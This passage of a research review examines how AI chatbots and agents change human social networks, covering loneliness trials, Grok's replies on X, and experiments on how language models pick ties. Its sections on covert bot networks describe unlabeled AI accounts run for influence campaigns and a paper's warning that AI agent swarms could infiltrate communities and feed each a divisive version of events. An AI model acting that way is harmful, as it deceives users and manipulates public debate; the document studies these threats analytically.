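The result was different for a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a fall in connection. This measure is more stable than the single question about emotional isolation, and probably closer to what a network researcher would want to know. It gives little sign that chatbots lead people to lose relationships, but the survey can't rule that out, because a stable measure may take longer than four months to change.

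In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and then 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person. The link was modest (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and similar for people who confided more in their chatbots or used them more for companionship.

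The researchers interpret this as displacement, meaning that time with the chatbot replaces time with people. But they asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. People who already spent most evenings alone in 2024 would produce the same correlation. The direction of causation is hard to establish because loneliness and AI companionship often go together from the start. The French research centre CRÉDOC (2026) found that 23% of people under 40 had an AI friend, partner or source of psychological support, and that such use was linked to feeling lonely and unwell.

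### Two weeks without an assistant

People use general-purpose assistants mostly for tasks such as finding a recipe, writing a paragraph or fixing a bug, and only a little for companionship. They might once have asked a person for help with many of these tasks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took the assistant away to test whether people turn to each other less when they have one.

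They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 services. The one-day group was the control. Its members had also agreed to give up AI for money, so the two groups were more alike than volunteers and ordinary users would have been.

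| Outcome, compared with the one-day group | Effect of 14 days without AI (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 | 0.016 |

In short daily surveys, the 14-day group also reported interacting with more people, and the gap grew over the two weeks. Time spent working did not change significantly.

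When Zhao and colleagues asked the 14-day group what had changed, 42% of answers described little or no change in their social lives. About 19% described seeking out more interaction, and about 8% explicitly mentioned turning to people for help they would otherwise have sought from an AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Another 9% mentioned having free time or fewer distractions because they used their devices less. So the extra contact came partly from needing help and partly from having more time, but the trial doesn't show how much each contributed.

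Participants knew which group they were in, so those who gave up AI for two weeks might have reported becoming more sociable because they expected to. More people dropped out of the control group (26%) than out of the 14-day group (14%), though the researchers got similar results when they reweighted the data to allow for this. They had designed the trial to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect on loneliness during the two weeks. Repeated surveys make small effects easier to detect, but a second trial is still worth running to check a result with p = 0.028.

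Even so, the American and French trials are more convincing together than either alone. One took AI away from people who mostly used it for tasks, and the other added personal conversations. In both, the group with more AI was lonelier and spent less time with other people. Because the trials have different weaknesses, no single mistake would explain both results.

Neither trial counted ties. A person who sees more people in two weeks may have made a new friend, but in that short a time they are much more likely to have had lunch with colleagues they already knew.

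### Fewer questions or fewer ties?

When people ask an AI instead of a person, the change is easiest to see on public question-and-answer sites. The best-known studies are dated, since they cover the first months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but their comparisons are still useful. In a 2024 paper, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25% within six months of the release. They compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was harder to get, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was not yet much help.

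Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found that visits and questions on Stack Overflow declined, especially on topics that ChatGPT handled well, while Reddit's developer communities showed no such decline. The researchers suggest that social bonds among members protected the Reddit communities. That is plausible, although people also go to Reddit for news, jokes and arguments that ChatGPT could not replace. Burtch and colleagues found that the decline on Stack Overflow was concentrated among newer users, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among experienced and inexperienced users.

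Neither result measures how many ties disappeared. On Stack Overflow, the person who asks and the person who answers are usually strangers who may never meet again. A missing question there might mean one fewer reply between strangers, or that a newcomer missed a first contact with people they would have come to know.

The problem is worse for email and chat at work, where people have lasting ties and researchers see only the messages. Suppose Ines in sales emails Omar in engineering twice a month on average, at random times, and a researcher counts them as tied in any month with at least one email. The chance of recording the tie in a given month is

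chance = 1 − e^(−average number of emails)

which is about 86%. Now Ines gets an AI assistant and asks it half of her questions, so she emails Omar once a month on average. The chance falls to 63%. If everyone in the company behaved like Ines, the number of recorded ties would fall by about 27%, though every pair would still be in touch.

A longer window reveals the difference. Over a full year, the chance of at least one email is above 99.9% at either rate, so ties that have only become quieter reappear. Ties that have ended stay missing. A researcher who sees a drop in monthly ties can therefore count them again over a quarter and over a year. If the drop shrinks as the window grows, people are writing less but still know each other. (They may also have moved to the phone or the kitchen, which no email log will show.)

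Workplace research has mostly measured output and time. In an experiment at Procter & Gamble, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that individuals with AI developed product ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it. This gives a company a reason to put fewer people on a task, but it doesn't show what happens to colleagues who no longer work together. In a randomised trial across 66 firms, Dillon and colleagues (2025) found that workers with an AI assistant spent less time on email, while their time in meetings did not change significantly. They may have emailed fewer people, or written to the same people more quickly.

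Data from open-source software come closer to measuring the network because they record who worked on what. Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) found that developers with free access to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, did more coding and less project management, and that more of their work was independent rather than collaborative. Project management includes much of the communication between developers, such as discussing problems and reviewing other people's changes. However, two developers who stop reviewing each other's code may still be friends, and two who appear in the record as collaborators may never have spoken.

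### Asking people to name their contacts

Sociologists have an older way to get at ties that leave no digital record. A name-generator survey asks each respondent to list people who play a certain part in their life. The classic American version asks with whom they have discussed important matters in the past six months. The survey then goes through three steps:

1. The respondent gives names or initials, often up to a limit such as five.
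2. For each name, the respondent answers questions about the person's age, gender and politics, how they know each other, and how often they talk.
3. For each pair of names, the respondent says whether those two people know each other.

The answers describe the respondent's personal network. Suppose Ana names Ben, Chloe and Dan, and says that only Ben and Chloe know each other. One of the three possible ties among her contacts exists, so her network's density is 1/3. If two of the three agree with her about the street closure, the proportion of like-minded contacts is 2/3. A survey of a thousand people can estimate these figures for a whole country without access to any platform.

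Ana might include ChatGPT in her list. The classic question asks about people, so some respondents who confide in a chatbot will leave it out and others will include it. The researcher has to decide how to handle a listed chatbot, and the choice affects the results.

Imagine 1,000 respondents, of whom 900 name four people each and the other 100 name two people and an AI.

| How the researcher treats the AI | Average number of contacts |
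|---|---|
| Counts it as a contact | 3.9 |
| Deletes it and keeps the respondent | 3.8 |
| Drops every respondent who named it | 4.0 |

Deleting the AI gives the right figure for the human-only graph. Dropping the respondents who name an AI removes exactly the people whose networks the study is about, and it makes everyone look better connected than they are. This differs from dropping people who name a dog or a film star, which researchers have good reasons to do because surveys attract joke answers.

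The limit on names creates a less obvious error. Say Ana has five confidants and lists all five. A year later she still has them, but she has also begun talking to a chatbot and lists it third. The form now has room for only four of her friends, so the fifth is left off. Deleting the chatbot from the data afterwards doesn't restore that friend, so the survey shows Ana losing a human tie she still has. Across many respondents, this would look like AI displacing friendships.

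A survey can avoid confusion over whether a chatbot counts as a person by asking about people first and about AI in a separate question. CRÉDOC's survey asked directly about AI friends, partners and psychological support. Adding a question like that to a name-generator survey, and asking the same respondents both questions every year, would show whether people who start confiding in an AI go on to name fewer people. Selection would still be a problem, since someone who has just lost a friend may be more likely to start confiding in one.

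### The friend at the other end

All the evidence so far comes from the people who use the AI. The table shows what each main study recorded about their contact with others.

| Study | People | Length | Comparison | Contact with other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 28 days | Carrying on as usual | Meals alone, meetings with friends and relatives |
| MIT Media Lab and OpenAI | 981 | 4 weeks | Other kinds of chatbot conversation | Self-reported socialising |
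| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 21 days | Word games | Perceived effect on relationships |
| UBC | 296 | 2 weeks | A fellow student, or a journal | Whether people kept up the routine |
| Folk and Dunn | Over 2,000 | 12 months | The same people over time | A scale of social connection |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 followed up | About 12 months | Heavier and lighter users | Time with others in person, at the end only |
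| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 14 days | One day without AI | Number of people met, time spent socialising |

Zhang and colleagues argue that when someone turns to an AI companion, their partner, relatives and friends lose company and support too. The survey didn't include those people, so it couldn't test this, but the argument is a good one because spending time together takes both people.

The loss to others could be larger or smaller than the loss to the user. Suppose Ana usually has dinner with Ben on Fridays, but one Friday she stays in and talks to a chatbot. A trial that follows Ana records one extra dinner alone. If Ben also eats alone, there are actually two. If he eats with Chloe, who would otherwise have eaten alone, Ana's extra dinner alone is offset by one fewer for Chloe, and the total doesn't change. The French trial can't distinguish these cases, though they affect the network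 very differently.

The same applies in reverse to the people who gave up AI. When one of them phoned a relative for a recipe, the relative may have been delighted to hear from them or annoyed at another interruption. A colleague who suddenly has to answer everybody's questions might be glad when people start using AI again.

Researchers could find out by combining a deactivation trial with a name-generator survey. Before the trial, each participant would name five friends, whom the researchers would also invite to take the surveys. The researchers would randomly choose which participants give up AI. They would ask the friends before, during and six months after the trial whom they had seen and whom they would turn to for help. If only two friends per participant agreed, a trial with 625 participants would also survey 1,250 friends. Their answers would provide less information than those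 of 1,250 independent people, because two friends of the same participant share that participant's assignment.

This would still show only what happens when one person in a circle of friends gives up AI while the others keep it. To find losses among people who never use an assistant, like those among non-borrowers in the microfinance villages, researchers would have to randomise whole offices or student halls and ask everyone in them to name their contacts.

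## Do AI accounts take central positions on platforms that people use?

Outsiders can't see when someone asks a private assistant a question instead of a friend, but on X they can read the exchange. Anyone there can tag @grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and it answers in the same thread. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts that called on Grok in the last seven days of August 2025. That week was unusually busy, possibly because of a marketing video, but the average over the study's three months was still about 3.9 million posts a week.

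Presumably no person on X gets as many questions as Grok, so it is probably one of the most central accounts on the platform, measured by how often people tag it. Grok can't follow anybody, although Mei and colleagues saw it promise to follow users back.

### How much attention Grok's replies get

An AI account can be asked many questions and still have few readers. Mei and colleagues found that Grok answered about 62% of the posts that tagged it, and that half of its answers had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found a median of 44 views in an earlier sample. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt whole threads to compare Grok's posts with people's posts in the same conversation.

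| Dataset | Period in 2025 | How the researchers found conversations | Size | Attention to Grok's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | 15 August to 17 November | 500 Grok replies a day, in English, with more from busy hours | 41,735 interactions | 56.9% got no reply, 75.2% no likes |
| Bobek and colleagues | 7 March to 28 May | Searches for Grok's replies minute by minute, in all languages | 169,137 pairs of prompt and reply | Median of no replies and no likes |
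| Migliarini and colleagues | March to early October | Up to 300 threads every six hours, found through Grok's replies | 182,707 threads with 1.1 million posts | Average of 2.55 replies, against 4.48 for people's posts |

Much of the low attention comes from where Grok's answers appear. Bobek and colleagues found that 79.8% of prompts were replies inside existing threads. In the later sample, people tagged Grok a median of 7.8 hours after the opening post, when most readers had probably moved on. The people who tagged it also had fewer followers than the people who started the threads. A person who replied at the same point in the thread might not have received much more attention.

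Migliarini and colleagues partly addressed this problem by leaving out opening posts and comparing only posts within the same thread. Grok's posts got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's. They conclude that the model discourages discussion.

I'm not convinced by the second figure, because it may count Grok's own answers as replies to people's posts. Imagine that Dan posts a claim, Ana replies by asking Grok whether it is true, Grok answers her, and nobody writes anything else. Ana's post has one reply and Grok's has none, but Ana's only reply came from Grok. Exchanges like this must be common in the dataset, because the researchers found the threads by looking for Grok's replies. They say they removed opening posts from the comparison, but they don't mention removing Grok's answers. If Grok answers a post at most once, its answers could account for up to about half of the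 gap between 4.48 and 2.55. That part of the gap would disappear if the researchers counted only replies from people.

The number of people who use Grok regularly is also uncertain. Bobek and colleagues report that 76.8% of users asked Grok only once, but they sampled posts rather than people, so someone who asks often may appear only once. If a sample includes one post in 20 and every user has asked Grok ten times, about 79% of the users in the sample will still appear only once. The 76.8% figure therefore doesn't establish whether most users' ties to Grok consist of one question or many.

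### Central by which tie?

The figures above describe a typical reply, but centrality is a property of an account, and Grok's account gets a lot of attention in total even though a typical reply gets little. During Mei and colleagues' study, Grok posted about 204,000 English replies a day. These averaged 147 views each, a mean raised by a few replies with far more views than the median, which makes roughly 30 million views a day in English alone. If 43% of those replies get at least one reply, people respond to about 88,000 of them a day.

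Which figure to use depends on the worry.

| Worry | Measure that fits | What the Grok data show |
|---|---|---|
| People take their questions to an AI | Number of different people who tag it, and how often | Millions of tags a week, but an uncertain number of regular users |
| One company's model reaches a huge audience | Total views of all its replies | Roughly 30 million a day in English |
| People treat the AI as a fellow member of the conversation | Replies from people per post, compared with human posts in similar places | Probably fewer than people get, by an uncertain margin |
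| People spread what the AI writes | Reposts | None for 95.2% of replies |
| The AI replaces contact between people | Replies between people in comparable threads with and without it | Nothing yet |

Betweenness would be a poor measure for the last worry because, as with the office assistant, a path through Grok doesn't mean that anything passes along it. Grok can, however, look up what people post on X, and Mei and colleagues classified about 3% of interactions as requests for inside information about the platform or its users. Some information therefore does travel from one user to another through Grok, but betweenness would count the other 97% of interactions in the same way.

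Several AI accounts can also make a network look more divided than it is. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) studied fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. The news site Indicator reported the study's estimate of almost 1.4 million requests between March and September 2025, while a later version of the paper counts 1,671,841 in English from February to September. In both reports, fact-checking requests make up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

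In the full graph, an algorithm that finds groups might therefore gather Republicans around one bot and Democrats around the other, even if ties between Republicans and Democrats had not changed. Deleting both bots before running the algorithm would prevent this. The difference between the bots could still affect what people believe, since the two bots agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both rated.

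### Would people have answered each other?

None of the reported figures show whether Grok replaces conversations between people, starts new ones, or does neither. Say Dan posts that a bridge has collapsed, and Ana tags Grok underneath to ask whether that's true. Without Grok, she might have asked Dan, and one of his followers who lives near the bridge might have replied. Or she might have scrolled on without asking anyone. Grok's answer might also start a conversation between Ana and another reader.

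The evidence is mixed. The delay of several hours suggests that many people who could have answered had already left. But in 18.9% of the interactions in Mei and colleagues' sample, someone used Grok to support an argument, often against another user. People in those threads were already talking to each other, and Grok could have either prolonged or ended the exchange.

When Ana tags Grok under Dan's post, X records her question as a reply to Dan. If a researcher removes Grok's account and its answers, the data still contains a tie from Ana to Dan, although she may never have meant to speak to him. Around four-fifths of prompts to Grok are inside existing threads, so millions of these apparent human ties could appear every week. To graph only the ties between people, a researcher would also need to leave out posts that address only Grok.

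The closest thing to evidence of displacement comes from Community Notes, X's system in which volunteers write and rate short corrections to posts. According to Indicator, Zhou and Hou used the programme's activity in the three months before Grok's launch to project its activity in the three months after. Requests for notes, notes written, ratings and the number of contributors were all lower than projected. Renault and colleagues also observed fewer proposed notes and suggest that people may be using the bots as a substitute.

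Like PacSocial's test on Twitter, this comparison assumes that nothing else changed when the AI arrived, but Indicator describes the programme as already declining gently. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how many times people asked Grok about a post and whether the post got a request for a note or a note that raters found helpful. But their analysis included only posts that people had asked Grok about, so it couldn't have detected volunteers losing interest in the whole programme. Volunteers who stop writing notes also don't necessarily lose contact with anyone.

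A better test would compare threads, which these three datasets can't do because every thread in them contains Grok. Researchers could proceed like this:

1. Find threads at the moment when somebody first tags Grok.
2. Match each one with a thread where nobody has tagged Grok yet, on the same topic, with the same age, a similar number of replies so far and an author with a similar following.
3. Remove Grok's posts, and posts that address only Grok, from both threads.
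4. Over the next day, count how many pairs of people reply to each other, and how many of them had never done so before.

Indicator's public tracker, introduced in *who gets grokked the most*, shows which posts draw the most fact-checking requests and could help with the first step. The matching is the weak part because somebody doubted the claim in one thread and perhaps nobody did in the other, and doubt affects conversations with or without an AI.

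The 38% of tags that Grok leaves unanswered offer a way around this, because those threads can be compared with threads where somebody wanted an answer and Grok gave one. If Grok failed to reply because of a technical fault or a limit on free use, and not because of what the person had asked, the two groups of threads should otherwise be similar. (Paying users had looser limits, so comparing free users with each other would be safer.) More replies between people in the unanswered threads would suggest that Grok's answers cut conversations short.

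Even this comparison would miss people who never asked a person because they knew they could ask Grok. To measure this effect, X would have to turn Grok off in randomly chosen threads and tell users before they wrote anything. Periods when xAI has disabled Grok for everyone could give a rougher estimate.

### Fewer insults, or fewer replies?

A reply graph counts an insult as a tie, so fewer replies between people could sometimes be an improvement. In *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, Caramancion (2026) examined 100 replies that corrected false claims about elections, vaccines, immigration, climate change and mass shootings. People made 50 of the corrections themselves and called on Grok or cited it in the other 50. Within 24 hours, 36 of the direct corrections had drawn a personal attack on the person who made them, compared with none of those made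 through Grok.

The difference is large, but the way Caramancion chose the corrections probably exaggerates it. Each correction had to have at least one reply. A direct correction usually met this requirement because a person had responded, but a post asking Grok whether a claim is true could meet it with Grok's answer alone. Some of these posts may therefore have escaped insults because no person replied. Insults aimed at Grok instead of the user would not have counted either, and Mei and colleagues found many people arguing with Grok or calling it biased.

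People who use Grok may also phrase things more politely, and Caramancion says the data can't establish a cause. Even without these problems, a result of zero in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. A useful follow-up would count only corrections that at least one person had replied to, and check whether the two people kept talking.

### Covert accounts

Grok posts from a single labeled account, whereas covert AI networks use many unlabeled ones. The best-described of these networks had no central account. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found it through ChatGPT refusals that the bots had posted by mistake. They searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase that often began those refusals at the time, and noticed that some of the accounts kept linking to the same three websites. This led them to 1,140 accounts, which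 they named fox8 after one of the sites. Most of the accounts promoted cryptocurrency.

Each bot had an average of 13.7 followers within fox8, with a standard deviation of only 5.2. People's follower counts vary far more, so Yang and Menczer concluded that somebody had engineered the pattern. They also compared fox8 with 7,972 other accounts that had posted the same phrase, most of them probably run by people. The chance of a reply from one account to another was 0.2% within fox8 and 0.016% within the comparison group. Replies between the two groups were extremely rare.

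A botnet like this changes the full graph without taking a central position. It adds about 15,600 follows, all inside one tight cluster, which makes the platform look more divided. We learn less from these follows about the bots' contact with people. Each bot had 74 followers on average, so about 60 came from outside the botnet, and they could have been people or other bots. Yang and Menczer also saw the bots reply to and repost outside accounts, mostly ones about cryptocurrency, but those actions don't show how much attention the bots received.

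More recent covert networks have also had trouble getting noticed. In August 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of 200,000 accounts, about 200 of which posted against AI data centres, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. 24matins' *Sur X, 200.000 bots visaient le débat américain sur l'IA et l'énergie* (2026) adds that the campaign used content from ChatGPT. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Clemson University researcher then found that most of the bots X had blamed had no engagement. Yet TechRadar's headline gives them thousands of followers. As with Grok, how prominent the accounts look depends on which tie is measured, but here they look more prominent by follows than by engagement.

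The Iran-linked accounts attracted nearly 80,000 followers, but that figure doesn't show whether any of those followers gained or lost ties to each other.

### Warnings about swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect future campaigns to work differently, using swarms of AI agents that keep separate identities, coordinate with each other and learn from people's reactions. They argue that these agents could map who is tied to whom, join vulnerable communities, and feed each community a different version of events to keep groups apart.

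They also think mobilisation often begins at the edge of a network, and suggest that swarms could work from there instead of taking central positions. This is plausible, given what the single bot in Shirado and Christakis's cooperation game achieved from the edge.

Swarms of AI accounts might make some human accounts more central. Schroeder and colleagues fear that if AI posts flood people's feeds, users and ranking algorithms will favor celebrities and big brands, and ordinary people will get less attention. The in-degree Gini coefficient of the human-only graph would then rise, even if no AI account became a hub.

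The article warns of these effects on human ties but doesn't measure any of them. As a reason for caution, it also cites the 2016 Russian campaign on Twitter, where 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human labour and blunt messages limited that campaign, and that language models remove those limits. They may be right that language models reduce the labour of writing messages, but the Chinese accounts had ChatGPT and most of them still got no engagement.

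### Bots and the loss of ties among protesters

One study has measured how ties between people changed after contact with bots on a real platform. In *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026) followed core participants in the Black Lives Matter protests on Twitter in 2020. They mapped who retweeted whom at the peak on 7 and 8 June and again from the start of September. They then removed the accounts they had classified as bots and measured, on the human-only graph, how often a person's contacts were tied to each other and how dense the ties were inside communities.

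Both fell more where people had more contact with bots during the peak. The pattern appeared in 3,291 personal networks and several hundred communities, and the loss was concentrated among supporters of the movement. In personal networks whose members had no contact with bots, ties among contacts tended to become denser after the peak.

Li and colleagues removed the bots first, so this isn't simply a composition effect. The bots may have weakened ties between people, and Li and colleagues write as though they did, describing bots as "dissolving" the ties that hold a movement together. But nobody assigned bots to communities at random. Bots that seek attention will gather where a post has gone viral, and so will crowds of strangers who retweet each other for two days and then leave. Those ties would fade even without bots. Li and colleagues control for what each network looked like before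 the protests peaked, which helps, but it can't fully account for a crowd that formed during the peak.

The classification also labels 55% of the accounts as bots, and any person mislabeled as a bot disappears from the human-only graph along with their ties. The data come from 2020, so these bots were much simpler than today's agents. PacSocial's bots were associated with more ties between people, not fewer, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because introducing two strangers is quite different from filling their feeds with retweets.

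## What networks do language models build when they choose the ties?

The bots in the Black Lives Matter study mostly retweeted, and people decided whom to retweet or follow. Newer agents can make that kind of decision too, for their own accounts or for their users. An assistant that picks five people for its user to meet at a conference is choosing ties between people, so it matters what the assistant looks for in a candidate.

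### Asking a model to pick a contact

In the usual experiment, researchers give a language model a list of candidates and ask whom it would connect to. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, tell the model that it is joining a growing social network and give it one trait, such as its gender. They then show it a list of existing members, identified by meaningless codes, with each member's gender and number of connections. The model has to pick a fixed number of them, usually three. Its picks become ties, and the process repeats with a new list for each newcomer until the network has hundreds of members.

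The picks alone don't show what the model was looking for, because a popular candidate may also be a similar one. A discrete-choice model separates the two. Papachristou and Yuan (2025), in *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*, use this one:

probability of a candidate = (popularity^a × similarity^b × shared contacts^c) / sum of the same product over all candidates

Popularity is the candidate's number of ties, and similarity is the number of traits the candidate shares with the chooser. The fitted weights a, b and c are the values that make the actual picks most likely. If b is 1, a candidate with twice the similarity of an otherwise equal candidate is twice as likely to get the tie. If b is 2, the candidate is four times as likely. A weight of zero means the feature had no effect on the model's picks, and a negative weight means the model was less likely to pick candidates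 who had more of it.

Papachristou and Yuan started from real networks, including Facebook friendships at American colleges and calls between employees of a company. They deleted one of a member's ties, then gave the model a list of candidates that included the lost contact. An earlier version of the study, *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (Papachristou and Yuan, 2024), lists the weights for the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the company.

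| Model | Caltech: popularity | Caltech: similarity | Caltech: shared contacts | Company: popularity | Company: similarity | Company: shared contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.20 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 1.06 | −0.94 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 2.13 | 0.44 | 1.38 | −0.85 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.41 | 1.95 | 0.59 | 0.42 | −1.84 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.71 | −2.44 | 1.13 |
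| Llama 3 70B | 0.28 | 2.43 | 0.84 | 1.04 | −0.36 | 0.71 |

At Caltech, similarity had the largest weight for four of the five models and tied for the largest for Claude. If one candidate was twice as similar as another, then by the formula GPT-4o mini was 4.4 times as likely to choose it. The less similar candidate would have needed about 77 times as many ties as the other to make up for this.

In the company, the models preferred people who were unlike them. Papachristou and Yuan describe similarity as the strongest influence there too, but with the opposite sign. In the earlier table, this is true of GPT-4 and Claude, but popularity had a larger weight for the other three models.

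The apparent preference for people unlike themselves may also reflect a preference for managers. In the models' stated reasons, subordinates wanted to know managers for the sake of their careers. If everyone prefers managers, subordinates choose people unlike themselves and managers choose people like themselves. When most employees are subordinates, the average weight on similarity is then negative, even though nobody prefers people for being different. Estimating separate weights for managers and subordinates would distinguish the two explanations.

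On a platform, a ranking algorithm usually decides which candidates an agent sees. Papachristou and Yuan imitated this by having a simple friend-recommendation program choose the candidates. The order of the models' preferences stayed mostly the same, but the dominant preference tended to get stronger. If a recommender and an agent both favoured similar people, a researcher could not tell from the resulting ties alone how much each had contributed.

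These experiments increased the number of ties by at most 5%. Component sizes also barely changed, and most of the effect was on local clustering. An audit that tracked only the largest component would have missed this effect, even though the models' preferences were strong.

### People with the same list

To check whether people choose the same way, Papachristou and Yuan recruited 100 people to imagine making friends at college and 103 to imagine making contacts at work. Each person saw three candidates, described by their similarity, number of ties and number of shared contacts, and picked one. The researchers gave the same lists of candidates to five language models.

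People and models put the three features in the same order of importance in both settings, and people also avoided similar candidates at work. The matching order is weak evidence of similarity, because a random order of three features would match one time in six. The predicted probabilities are better evidence, because the distance between people's and models' choices, on a scale from 0 to 1, was typically below 0.10 and never above 0.32.

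The survey shows that models fill in this questionnaire much as people do, but not whether people make friends this way. People don't see a similarity score when they meet someone, and the survey's respondents never had to spend time with the person they picked.

The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. Suppose a hundred newcomers each choose among the same three members, and the average person has a 60% chance of picking the first. People would give that member about 60 ties and split the other 40 between the other two. A hundred copies of one model that respond alike might give the first member nearly all 100. So agents can have the same average preferences as people and still produce a far more centralised network.

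### Popularity on the label

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert collected more than a million choices from GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout. When given only each member's number of connections, the models nearly always chose the members with the most.

This rule favors well-connected members more strongly than preferential attachment, the textbook model of how hubs form. In that model, a newcomer's chance of choosing a member is proportional to that member's number of ties. Given three members with 20, 10 and 10 ties, a newcomer would pick the member with 20 ties half the time under preferential attachment, while the language models would pick that member almost every time. But Mehdizadeh and Hilbert acknowledge that the prompt gave the models no other basis for choosing, and a person with only that information might well do the same.

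When the list also included a trait, the models traded off popularity against similarity. Political orientation separated the network most, and gender and education least. With GPT-4o mini, assortativity approached 1, which means complete separation, for almost every trait.

Averages like these hide some lopsided choices. For gender, about 45% of all ties went from a woman to a woman and about 25% from a man to a man. If men and women join in equal numbers, half of all ties start from each, so the full breakdown has to be roughly this:

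| Newcomer | Ties to women | Ties to men |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 45% | 5% |
| Man | 25% | 25% |

The models chose women nine times out of ten when the newcomer was a woman, but chose men and women equally often when the newcomer was a man. They may have favored both the newcomer's own gender and women, with about equal strength. These preferences would add up for female newcomers and cancel out for male ones. Women ended up with more ties as a result. Similarly, the models made people without a degree more likely to seek out graduates than graduates were to seek out people without a degree. A single assortativity figure would not show these asymmetries, which is another reason to calculate homophily separately for each group.

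A million choices make chance errors tiny, but they don't make the prompt more realistic. The prompt names one trait, tells the model that it has that trait, and prints the trait beside every candidate, which probably encourages the model to choose by it. In a smaller test by Papachristou and Yuan, agents sorted themselves by favourite colour about as strongly as by hobbies. Favourite colour would probably matter less in a profile with forty other details.

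### Colleagues instead of friends

The preference for similarity can disappear when the model is hiring. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose one of six agents as a partner for a task. They told the model that all six were equally capable and differed only in personality. Five were unusually open, conscientious, extraverted, agreeable or neurotic, and the sixth was average.

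With no personality of its own, the model chose the conscientious agent in 68.7% of 150 trials, the open one in 22.0% and the neurotic one in 9.3%. It never chose the others. It chose the open agent for every creative task and the conscientious one for nearly every planning task.

In another 225 trials, the chooser had one of the five marked personalities and picked an agent like itself 11.1% of the time. A chooser with no personality didn't pick at random, and its choices would have matched these types 20% of the time, averaged over the five. Measured against that baseline, the shortfall is 8.9 percentage points, compared with 5.6 against the one in six (16.7%) that Wang and colleagues use.

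Nearly all of the shortfall in same-type choices comes from conscientious choosers, who picked their own type in 28.9% of trials instead of the expected 68.7%. They often explained that they could already handle the planning themselves. The other four types picked their own in 6.7% of trials, against an expected 7.8%. The evidence that agents seek partners who complement them therefore rests on 45 trials with one personality and one model. The evidence against agents preferring their own type is stronger, since no type showed a clear preference for its own.

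This is consistent with the friendship experiments. Here and in the company network, a prompt about work led models to choose ties based on usefulness, and prompts about friendship led them to choose based on similarity. An audit of an assistant that introduces people should use the assistant's real instructions, because changing "friend" to "colleague" could reverse the result.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, studied which agents other agents listen to. Their networks started with four agents and grew over 100 steps. Agents of two types worked on questions or debates. When one agent wrote to another, the recipient decided how much text, how many further rounds and how much reasoning effort to give the message. A type's influence was the attention its messages received divided by the attention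 it gave to others' messages.

When the types of agent differed only in model strength, agents with the stronger model usually had more influence. Job descriptions could reverse this. Agents told to explain had more influence than agents told to verify, even when the explainers ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the verifiers on the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. Over five rounds of communication, false claims spread in networks where the less reliable agents were central, while correct answers spread in networks where reliable agents were central.

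Part of the explainers' advantage came from the rules of the experiment. The program that paired up agents showed each type in proportion to the communication it already received. A type with 60% of the incoming communication would come up about 60% of the time, so it could keep its lead even if every agent treated every message alike. These rules don't favour explainers in particular, so the agents' own decisions presumably put them ahead. But the influence ratio partly measures the division of labour, because an explainer's job is to supply information and a verifier's is to take it in and check it.

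### A year on Chirper.ai

Researchers set up all of these choices themselves. On Chirper.ai, a platform much like X but with only language-model agents as members, they could instead observe about a year of ordinary activity. A person writes a short description of an agent, called a Chirper, and the platform then runs it. The agent has a memory of its past actions and repeatedly chooses its next one from a list that includes posting, searching, replying, following and unfollowing.

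Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 Chirpers between April 2023 and May 2024. They represented the content of each agent's posts as a list of numbers and used an algorithm to divide the follow network into communities. Agents were on average 1.22 times as similar in content to members of their own community as to other agents.

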